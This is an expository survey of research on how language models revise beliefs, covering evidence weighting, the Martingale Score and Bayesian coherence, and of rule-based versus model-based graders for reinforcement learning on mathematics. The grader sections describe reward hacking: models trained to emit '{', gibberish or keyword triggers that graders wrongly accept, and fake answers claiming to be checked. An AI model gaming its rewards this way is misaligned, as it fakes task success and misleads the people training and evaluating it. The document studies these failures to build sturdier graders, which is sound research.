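Arithmetic makes it possible to compare sources without arguing about the correct answer. In an example from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator reports 137 when the answer is 127. The study gave models the same wrong number as a message from the user or as the output of a tool, and measured how the odds between the suggested answer and the correct one changed. Its equation can be written as

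final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + effect of the message

The prior log-odds come from the probabilities the model gave the two answers before it received the message. The weight w measures how much of that prior the model keeps. Under Bayes' theorem, w is 1 and the reliability of the source affects only the last term. The output of a trustworthy calculator should therefore have a larger effect than a guess, but it should not reduce the weight on the prior.

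Suppose the prior odds are 16 to 1 against 137, and the message multiplies the odds in favour of 137 by 16. A reader who follows Bayes' theorem ends at even odds. If w is 0.5, the prior odds shrink to 4 to 1 against, and the message moves the model to 4 to 1 in favour.

All nine open models that did the arithmetic test gave their prior too little weight. The weight on the prior log-odds, w, ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, where 1 is full weight. In every model, w was lower for tool outputs (0.00 to 0.44) than for user messages (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B kept 60% of its prior log-odds when a user suggested the number and none when a tool did. The prior came from a prompt without the message, so it may not exactly match the model's view when the message is present. That could push the estimates of w below 1, but it would not easily explain why tools lowered w more than users did.

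The models were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer from a tool message than from a user message, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a tendency to please the user were the main cause. Every model adopted the wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" before it than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points. Some difference is reasonable because a reported calculation is usually better evidence than an opinion, but the models could not check whether the user had used a calculator.

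Recognising an error also did not reliably prevent a model from adopting it. The study asked models to judge a proposed solution to a logic problem and, in a separate prompt, to solve the problem with the same proposal in view. When models correctly rejected the proposal in the first prompt, they still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time in the second.

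## Scoring belief revision without an answer key: the Martingale Score

Geng and colleagues could show that a debate or a book changed a model's political answers, but not whether the answers should have changed. Without an answer key, a researcher can still look for patterns that good reasoning would not produce, whatever the truth is. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's prior predicts its update. If beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, the model's reasoning favours whatever it already thought. They call this belief entrenchment. It resembles the confirmation bias that *DERELAB* measured on logic problems, but researchers can detect it without knowing the correct answers.

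### A Bayesian's expected update is zero

Suppose a reader gives a claim about caffeine a probability of 0.8 and is about to see a study of a kind that reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time. A positive result has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and would raise her belief to about 0.90. A negative result has a probability of 0.38 and would lower it to about 0.63. The average of the two updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.80, the same as her original belief.

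This is the martingale property. In symbols, with E for the expected value:

E[posterior − prior | prior = p] = 0, for every p from 0 to 1

If the caffeine reader expected her belief to end up at 0.85 on average, she would already have reason to set it at 0.85 now. Researchers often say that a Bayesian cannot predict the direction of her next update, which is slightly imprecise. The caffeine reader expects a rise more often than a fall, but the fall would be larger, so she cannot expect a rise on average.

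Other studies apply the martingale property to language models differently. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) compares a model's prediction for the next item in a series with its prediction for items further ahead, which should match. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) checks whether a model's belief drifts when it answers the same question repeatedly without new evidence.

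### From the property to a slope

The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of the straight line that best fits a model's updates to its priors over many questions:

update = intercept + M × prior + error

M = Σ (update − mean update)(prior − mean prior) / Σ (prior − mean prior)²

The numerator is positive when high priors tend to rise and low priors tend to fall. If the average update is zero at every prior, the numerator averages out to zero, and so does M. The table shows the calculation for four invented questions with a mean prior of 0.5 and a mean update of 0.

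| Prior | Posterior | Update | Prior − mean | Product | Square of (prior − mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.1 | −0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.1 | −0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | | | 0.050 | 0.20 |

M is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so a belief that starts 0.1 higher rises by 0.025 more on average. With only four questions, a score this size could easily arise by chance. He and colleagues used more than 100 questions for each score and tested whether the score differed significantly from zero.

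They also tried predicting only whether a belief would rise or fall, and got erratic results. That version would have been unfair even to a perfect Bayesian like the caffeine reader, whose belief rises 62% of the time.

A score of zero does not show that a model reasons well. A model that never revises its beliefs scores zero. A model that adds 0.05 to every belief also scores zero, even though its updates are predictable, because the score is a slope and a constant shift changes only the intercept.

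### Scores in three domains

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view they hold strongly and invite counterarguments. In the third domain, paper review, a model decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a submission, given its abstract, the reviews and the replies to them.

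The model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It had either no system prompt, a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, or a prompt to argue only for its existing belief.

The study treats the new considerations a model discovers while reasoning as the evidence. The model received no new information from outside during that time, so this is not an ask-show-ask test. A perfect Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion from what she knew, so thinking alone would never change her beliefs, but real reasoners can discover new considerations by thinking.

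The table averages the published scores over the six models and three prompts, which gives 18 scores in each cell.

| Domain | Step by step: average score | Step by step: significantly above 0 | Debate: average score | Debate: significantly above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

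At a score of 0.10, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 grows by six points. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can accumulate. Five steps at 0.10 would widen a gap of 20 points to about 32.

He et al. conclude that entrenchment is widespread, that debate reduces it, and that DeepSeek-R1 is least prone to it. Debate lowered the scores in the first two domains, but in paper review it produced higher scores than step-by-step reasoning did.

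The prompt to argue only one side should have produced the most entrenchment, and in forecasting with step-by-step reasoning it mostly did. In paper review, however, three of the six models had negative scores with this prompt, as low as −0.149. No other scores among the 54 step-by-step results are negative, and these three are hard to explain if the score simply measures entrenchment. The study reports an average of 0.086 for step-by-step paper review, which matches the published scores only if their minus signs are dropped.

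### The link with accuracy

Forecasting questions eventually have outcomes, so He and colleagues could check whether entrenchment goes with worse answers. They compared the absolute value of the Martingale Score with the Brier score for each combination of model, prompt and method. In forecasting, larger Martingale Scores went with worse Brier scores. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse.

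This is the best evidence that the score measures something harmful, but it is a correlation across setups. The study calls it causal in places, but a prompt that makes a model reason badly could worsen both numbers separately. The evidence is weaker in paper review. A figure shows a positive relationship there too, but the limitations section says the study does not demonstrate one, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy answer key.

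He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective. That would be risky, because a model could reach a score of zero by never updating its beliefs. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a blog post that lists confirmation bias among seven failures of truth-seeking, gives another reason for caution. Training a model to do better on one of its measures rarely improved the others, and about half the time it did nothing or made them worse.

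### A language model reads the belief, and a formula scores it

The Martingale Score uses a model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning and assign a probability after each step, and a formula to compute the slope. He et al. preferred using GPT-4o to asking the tested models for probabilities, because models often state their confidence poorly.

However, they prompt GPT-4o to state its own belief after each step, "as an independent third-party observer", rather than the belief of the model that wrote the text. The recorded number therefore shows how far the text persuades GPT-4o. If a model is 90% sure of a claim but argues for it weakly, GPT-4o might reasonably write 0.6.

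A cautious grader can even make a model appear entrenched when it isn't. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.8 on one question and 0.2 on another throughout its reasoning. The grader records 0.6 and 0.4 after reading the opening lines, then 0.8 and 0.2 after reading the full arguments. The recorded updates are +0.2 and −0.2, a difference of 0.4, while the recorded priors differ by 0.2, so the slope is 2 when it should be 0.

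To check GPT-4o's readings, the study compared them with those of other graders given the same task.

| Grader | Problems | Correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator 1 | 20 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,834 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 283 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 373 | 0.75 |
| Human evaluator 2 | 18 | 0.72 |

He and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the grader's bias explains their results, given this agreement. But the correlations compare levels of belief, while the score depends on small changes in belief. Two graders can agree closely about which texts favour "yes" and still disagree about whether confidence grew by four points. Graders would also agree if they shared a bias, such as all starting cautiously. A better check, which the study does not report, would be to recompute the Martingale Score from each grader's readings.

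### Timid priors look like entrenchment

Poor calibration can produce a positive score in a model with no confirmation bias. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 10 are true. It then sees conclusive evidence on every claim and moves to 1 for the true claims and 0 for the false ones.

The average belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in one group and falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the other. The updates and the priors both differ by 0.4 between the groups, so the slope is 1, about four times the highest score in the study. Yet the model accepted all the evidence, including the evidence against its initial leaning on 20 claims. Its only error was that its initial beliefs were too close to 0.5.

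An overconfident model gets the opposite result. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to claims that are true 70% of the time and 0.1 to claims that are true 30% of the time, the same conclusive evidence gives a slope of −0.5.

Neither result contradicts the theorem, which is about the reasoner's own expectation. If a model gives each of the 100 claims a probability of 0.7, the expected number of true claims under its prior is 70. The researcher averages over the actual outcomes, and that average matches the one expected under the prior only if the prior was calibrated. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) makes the same distinction for hospital patients. The exact probability of an outcome, given all the records so far, is a martingale, but a model's estimate of that probability need not be.

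Distrust can have a similar effect. In Noor and Yang's model, a reader suspects that results may be fabricated and updates accordingly, although the results actually arrive as the official account says. Her average posterior can then shift from her prior in only three ways: towards "yes", towards "no", or towards whichever answer her prior favours. The slope is designed to detect the third, while a general lean towards "yes" or "no" would appear mainly in the intercept.

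The Brier results partly answer the calibration objection. If the positive scores came from underconfident priors being corrected towards the truth, the setups with high scores should have ended up more accurate, but in forecasting they ended up less accurate. But He and colleagues also report a small tendency for beliefs to move towards the truth during reasoning, so some of the slope may be justified. The same comparison can't be made for r/ChangeMyView, which had the highest step-by-step scores, because nobody can determine which of its moral and political claims are true.

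### Noisy readings push the score down

Random errors in reading a belief push the score the other way. If a grader happens to read a prior as 0.1 too high, the update calculated from it is 0.1 too low. High readings therefore tend to precede falls and low readings tend to precede rises, which is the familiar effect of regression to the mean. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, derive the size of the bias for a perfect Bayesian whose readings have independent errors:

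expected score = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true priors + variance of the errors)

If the true priors have a variance of 0.04 and the errors have a variance of 0.01, the expected score is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2, so a perfect Bayesian appears to move away from her prior beliefs.

Their correction uses three successive readings. It replaces the prior with the reading before it wherever the two errors could interact:

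corrected score = covariance(update, earlier reading) / covariance(prior, earlier reading)

The error in the earlier reading affects neither the prior nor the update, so it cannot create a false relationship between them. Akke and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated perfect Bayesian with added noise. The original formula gave −0.035, and the corrected one gave +0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero.

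Noise of this kind cannot explain the mostly positive scores that He and colleagues found, and correcting for it would make those scores larger. If independent errors made up just 5% of the variance in the readings, the average forecasting score of 0.037 would become about 0.09. However, the errors were probably not independent, because GPT-4o filled in the beliefs for a whole chain of reasoning in one reply. An error that affects the prior and posterior equally cancels out of the update and only pulls the slope toward zero. With the variances above, it would reduce a true score of 0.10 to 0.08.

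Noise also complicates comparisons. The slightly negative average for debates about forecasts could mean that debate prevents entrenchment, or that noise hid it.

### Overreaction when data arrive

Akke and colleagues applied the corrected score to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments from existing datasets, and after each batch of results they reasoned about what to try next. A second model, GPT-5-mini, used that reasoning to estimate how likely each option, such as a particular solvent, was to be part of the best combination. The scores were negative at every step, which Akke and colleagues interpret as overreaction to new data. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

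They confirmed this with a measure from economics. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed that a Bayesian's uncertainty must fall, on average, by as much as her beliefs move. For a yes/no claim, movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). Going from 0.5 to 0.8 produces a movement of 0.09 and reduces uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16, also by 0.09. Going from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and then to 0.8 again produces a movement of 0.27 for the same reduction. If that happens regularly, the reasoner is overreacting. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) stresses that the equality holds whatever process generates the evidence, so a researcher doesn't need to know that process.

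The two studies are compatible if models become more entrenched in their beliefs while reasoning alone but overreact when they see results, and Akke and colleagues present their findings as complementary. But the calibration problem affects their study too. The beliefs that GPT-5-mini extracted were overconfident, and the researchers could not tell whether the tested models or the grader caused this. Overconfident priors produce negative slopes even when models don't overreact, and correcting for noise does not fix this.

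### Can a predictable update be rational?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst rejects the assumption that a rational person's expected update must be zero. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical blog post, quotes his main example. Haley wonders whether a fair coin landed heads. She has seven seconds to look at a string of letters and blanks. If the coin landed heads, some English word completes the string, as "planet" completes P_A_ET, and if it landed tails, no word does.

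Haley knows the coin landed heads if she finds a word. If she doesn't find one, she is unsure what to think, because she may have missed an easy one. Dorst calls such evidence ambiguous. He proposes that a string with a completion looks subtly word-like, and that Haley should respond to this even though she cannot be sure she has noticed it.

| Case | Probability | Rational belief in heads, according to Dorst | Standard Bayesian belief |
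|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.50 |

On Dorst's account, Haley starts at 0.50 and can expect to end at 0.58. On the standard account, she learns only whether her search succeeded, so she must respond the same way in both cases where it failed, and her expected final credence stays at 0.50.

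The post replies that Dorst never specifies what Haley observes. If she notices that the string looks word-like, that is an observation, and she can assign it a probability in advance. Her expected update is then zero again. If she cannot assign that probability, her predictable updates are an understandable result of limited thinking, but they are not rational.

A commenter on the post adds an argument about money. Suppose Haley values a contract that pays $1 on heads at $0.50 now, and expects to value it at $0.52 after the search. Someone can buy that contract from her for $0.50 and also pay her $0.48 now for a contract, delivered after the search, that pays $1 on tails. One of the two contracts must pay, so the buyer gets a certain dollar for $0.98. Someone replies that Dorst could say Haley would refuse to sell the second contract today, but asks why she would refuse $0.49 for something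 she expects to be worth less, on average, a few seconds later.

Dorst's example resembles step-by-step reasoning, where a model also searches its memory for something it may not find. But Haley's beliefs drift towards heads whatever her prior, which would affect the intercept more than the slope. This kind of search could explain a positive Martingale Score only if the arguments that are easy to recognise favoured whichever side the model already preferred. Dorst's defence is also harder to apply to stated beliefs. If Haley wrote down 2/3 whenever she had missed a word and 1/3 whenever there was none, she could tell from the number how the coin had landed.

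A set of bets that guarantees a loss, called a Dutch book, can also expose beliefs that are inconsistent at a single moment. If a model values a $1 contract on an event at $0.60 and a $1 contract against it at $0.50, buying both at those prices costs $1.10 but pays only $1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books to check models' probabilities for forecasting questions, across separate prompts and within one chat. The paper treats consistency as a precondition for comparing a model with an ideal Bayesian.

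### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* also scores consistency rather than truth, but it compares each update with one calculated from the model's own probabilities. One set of items asks about a speaker's favourite novelist, with Jane Austen and Charles Dickens among the options. The evidence might be that the speaker prefers reading "subtle irony". For options A and B:

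expected update = log [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

observed update = log [P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

All probabilities are the tested model's token probabilities. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation. The table's gradient is the slope of observed updates against expected updates, and it should be 1.

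| Model family | Parameters (billions), smaller / larger model | Coefficient, smaller / larger | Gradient, smaller / larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.477 / 0.595 | 0.351 / 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.00 | 0.505 / 0.681 | 0.340 / 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.31 | 0.594 / 0.688 | 0.295 / 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.658 / 0.739 | 0.381 / 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.77 | 0.667 / 0.743 | 0.390 / 0.482 |

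Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. Age may explain some of this, since GPT-2 is both the oldest and the smallest family, but the coefficient also rose with size within every family, except between one pair of GPT-2 models. The study covers only models without chat training, none with more than about 15 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about current chatbots.

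An earlier study found no such improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* suggests that this was because the earlier study used an error measure, which can give better scores to less confident models. In the extreme case, a model that gives every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so its error is zero although it has learned nothing.

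A correlation avoids that problem but doesn't measure the size of updates. A model that always moved a third as far as it should would get a perfect correlation, which is why the gradient also matters. Neither number shows whether the model's assumptions are true. A model that associated subtle irony with Dickens rather than Austen, and revised its beliefs accordingly, would be fully coherent.

The coefficient and the Martingale Score can complement each other. A model that never updates gets an ideal Martingale Score of 0, but its gradient of 0 shows the failure. But the coefficient requires token probabilities for the evidence as well as the answers, so it would be hard to apply to a long debate or to a model available only through its developer's interface.

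The result may also depend on whether a researcher infers the belief from a model's answers or from its internal activity. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had open models play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. They trained simple statistical models to infer that information from the language models' internal activity. In four of five tests, the inferred beliefs were more accurate than the language models' own answers. But the inferred beliefs also became less coherent by Bayesian standards as a game went on, so a test that stops after one or two updates could miss this decline.

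## Rule-based and model-based graders compared on mathematical answers

He and colleagues could check GPT-4o's readings of a belief only against other readers, since nobody knew the correct reading. Mathematics problems come with reference answers, and a careful person can usually tell whether a reply means the same thing as the reference. Researchers can therefore count a grader's false rejections and false acceptances separately. These errors matter in practice because developers train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, using the grader's verdict as the reward, so the errors affect what the model learns.

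### How a rule compares two answers

A rule-based grader for mathematics first extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the model is instructed to put it in. It then normalises the answer and the reference, for instance by deleting spaces and turning typesetting commands into algebra, and compares the two. The simplest graders compare characters, so they reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Better ones check whether two numbers are equal, or whether one formula minus the other simplifies to zero.

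A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. The table lists some correct answers that at least one common rule rejected. They come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026).

| Reference | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | The same four pairs, each in its own box |
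| (1,7,103,105), (3,5,101,107) | The same two lists in the opposite order |
| π/4 | 45° |
| The number of ways to choose 4 things from n, in symbols | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 |
| "The generating function is", then a product over n | The same product over m, without the words |

A programmer can add a rule for each case, but some of these answers are correct only in context. The answer 45° matches π/4 because the question asked for an angle, though 45 and 0.785 are different as plain numbers. A list of solutions can be in any order, but (6,3) and (3,6) are different pairs, so a rule that always ignored order would accept wrong answers. Some existing rules already accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a grader that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. It also cites an audit that gave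 four set-ups of common graders the same correct answers, rewritten in other forms. The share they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a hand check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were differences in language and formatting, followed by differences in notation, such as writing the interval (2, 5) as 2 < x < 5.

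The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. The rule may have rejected a much smaller share of all correct answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, and a grader rejects 60 of those answers along with the 100 wrong ones. Then 37.5% of the rejected answers are correct, but the grader has rejected only 6.7% of the correct answers.

### What a language model does with the same pair

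A model-based grader receives a prompt containing the reference answer and the answer to be graded, sometimes with the problem, and judges whether the two answers are equivalent. Most write out some reasoning first. Given 45° and π/4, a small DeepSeek model converted one to the other and accepted the answer.

The same flexibility lets incomplete answers through. In an example from Tao and colleagues, the reference is a long list of triples and the reply gives only part of it. All three rules rejected the reply, but OpenAI's o3 accepted it. In another example, the reference allows functions of the form ax + b with a > 0, and the reply leaves out the condition on a. o3 and one of the rules accepted it, though the omission may be harmless if the problem already implies that a is positive. In the one mistake found in the *TinyV* hand check, both models had also accepted an answer with a missing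 component.

### Error rates on fixed answers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected two answers to each problem. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, including some from general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

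The headline figure, that rules reject 14% of correct answers, is the average for the simplest of the three rules tested, which mostly compares characters. The other two, which can interpret formulas, rejected 7% to 8%. One of these, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, probably because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have more complicated answers.

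The researchers also built a hybrid grader, in which the rule grades every answer first and a language model then grades only the ones the rule rejects. The table uses Math-Verify as the rule and averages the published results over the four collections, for answers from one 32-billion-parameter model.

| Grader | Correct answers rejected: alone | With the rule first | Accepted answers that were wrong: alone | With the rule first |
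|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule) | 7.1% | | 0.5% | |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, not trained to grade | 23.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| The same model, trained to grade | 9.4% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| xVerify-3B, trained to grade | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| general-verifier 1.5B, trained to grade | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The small DeepSeek model rejected more correct answers than the rule did, because it overcomplicated easy cases. Applying the rule first, and the model only to answers the rule rejected, removed most of those errors. This hybrid accepts every answer the rule accepts, so it can reduce the rule's false rejections but not its false acceptances. The smallest differences in the last two columns mean little, since GPT-4o's labelling errors could be as large.

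### Training against each grader

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the graders' judgments as rewards. The table gives the trained model's test scores in percent. The first two rows show an average over six mathematics tests, and the third shows a graduate-level science test. The best hybrid used the untrained DeepSeek model in the first row and general-verifier in the other two.

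| Training problems | Before training | Rule only | Best hybrid | Hybrid with DeepSeek trained to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Training DeepSeek to grade made it more accurate on fixed answers, but it was a worse source of rewards. On DeepscaleR, the reward suddenly rose after about 450 rounds of training. GPT-4o regraded a sample of answers at regular intervals, and its grades showed that the real success rate was falling. The 55.6 comes from the best point in that run, before the success rate collapsed.

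The model had learned to give wrong answers that the grader marked correct. Most were a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. In one case the problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3 and the model answered "{". The grader wrote that this was a set containing only 0.3, that such a set is equivalent to the number, and that the answer was therefore correct. It seems to have taken the 0.3 from the reference answer in its prompt.

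### Why accuracy on fixed answers is not enough

Random mistakes do surprisingly little damage in training. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 unless the grader rejects it, and a wrong answer earns 1 only if the grader accepts it, so the average advantage of being right is

advantage = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

On one standard test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Its advantage, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for an advantage of 0.50. As long as the advantage is positive, random errors mostly slow the learning. In another study they review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, leaving an advantage of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on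 that test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

The formula fails when a model can choose answers that trigger a mistake. Suppose a grader always accepts "{", and an untrained model gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts. A test on a fixed set of answers would hardly register the problem. But on a problem the model solves 20% of the time, "{" earns five times the average reward of an attempt to solve it, so training favours "{". If each round doubles the odds of that answer, it makes up about 1% of answers after seven rounds, 62% after fourteen and 99% after twenty. This growth would resemble the sudden surge that Huang and colleagues saw after hundreds of uneventful rounds.

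*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its grader from repeated rewards alone, without seeing how the grader works. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the grader was designed to accept any answer containing the word "python". The model's success rate at arithmetic fell to 0.6%, from 85.6% with a correct grader. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

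A researcher can look for such weaknesses before training by giving graders fake answers. Huang and colleagues tested 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The DeepSeek model accepted 23.6% of answers made up of meaningless symbols before it was trained to grade and 29.5% afterwards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of answers that contained only a statement that the answer was correct and had been checked. Size alone did not prevent these errors. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of all the fakes, but the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

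These probes do not fully predict what happens in training either. The model in training did not exploit the untrained DeepSeek grader, although that grader accepted nearly a quarter of the meaningless symbols. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to find this flaw, in which case a stronger model might find it.

xVerify-3B accepted only 0.4% of the fakes, and in training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. It gives a verdict without any written reasoning, which leaves less for a misleading answer to steer. Huang and colleagues recommend graders of this type, but xVerify is the only family of them that they tested, so something else about how its developers trained it could explain the result.

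### Harder answers

All the graders looked quite good on Huang and colleagues' four collections. Tao and colleagues tested some of these graders on 750 answers to 250 problems that are hard to grade. People had picked half of the problems because rules often reject correct answers to them. About half of the answers were correct.

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
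| Simple rule | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, used directly | 61.4% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify, as adapted in a training library | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| general-verifier | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, low threshold | 8.3% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, high threshold | 37.6% | 18.1% |

The share of correct answers that Math-Verify rejected rose from 7% to 61%, and the share that general-verifier rejected rose from 3% to 50%. So a language model is not necessarily the more lenient grader. The adapted rule had lower rates of both false acceptance and false rejection than general-verifier. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model, which scores an answer without seeing the reference. A researcher has to choose the passing score, and raising it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

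Tao and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-grade problems with AceMath-7B-RM as the only reward. The reward scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% to almost zero within 150 steps. Accuracy did not collapse when they trained on easy-to-grade problems.

Their own method, HERO, combines the two signals differently from Huang and colleagues' hybrid. The rule first sorts the answers into accepted and rejected, and the reward model then ranks the answers within each group. In one setting, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. An answer like "{" could therefore never earn more than one that the rule accepts. (When the rule rejects every answer to a problem, the reward model alone decides which is best, so some room for exploitation remains.)

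After training on easy-to-grade problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% on hard-to-grade tests with HERO, 57.1% with the rule alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. After training on hard-to-grade problems, the scores were much closer, at 56.5%, 54.2% and 53.7% respectively. Training on these problems with the rule alone raised the model's score on the hard-to-grade tests from 47.1% to 54.2%. The paper says this score fell below its starting point, but the 47.4% it cites is the score on the easy-to-grade tests.

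Aggarwal and colleagues studied graduate-level problems whose answers are matrices, sets, equations or piecewise functions. They collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed; each grader had accepted half of them. They had two people judge each answer and kept the 168 on which both people agreed. They mention testing 13 model-based graders and print results for nine, which agreed with the human verdict on 82% to 95% of the items. o3 agreed with it on 94% and Math-Verify on 6%.

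The 6% reflects how the sample was chosen, not Math-Verify's general accuracy. Math-Verify and o3 disagreed on every item, so Math-Verify's accuracy had to be 100% minus o3's. The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that 88 of those were wrong. A short answer that passes the rules is almost certainly correct. Rules clearly do accept some wrong answers when the answers are complicated, but a sample chosen for disagreement cannot show how often.

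The effect on training also depended on how difficult the answers were. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same small model with three graders on two sets of problems. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across their tests.

| Grader used as the reward | Mostly numerical answers | Complicated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

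The choice of grader made a difference of less than two points when the answers were numerical. When they were complicated, the large language model was a far better grader than the rule, while grading with the small one left the trained model worse than before. But the large grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had also written the complicated problems and produced their reference answers by majority vote, so it may have been unusually good at recognising matches to them. The gain still seems real, because the final tests used other problems and, for complicated answers, a different grader.

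### From equations to stated beliefs

Rule-based graders avoid most of the problems they have with mathematical answers when the answer is a probability or a choice from a short list. A matrix or a family of functions can be written in many ways, but a prompt can require a probability to be given as a number from 0 to 1 inside a fixed tag. In EDB-Bio and BeliefTrack, simple programs read such tagged answers almost without fail, and a scoring formula or a symbolic checker then graded them. A formula can score the distance between 0.79 and 0.8, so the grader doesn't need a rule for whether they match.

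An explanation of why a belief changed has no such form. In the two-study example, the correct posterior is 0.8, and a model could reach it by weighing the two studies or by ignoring both. A rule gives both models the same mark, just as graders in mathematics give full marks to a correct answer with faulty working. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this in a setting where a program could determine whether each reason a model cited had affected its decision. A grader that checked only the final decision ranked an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

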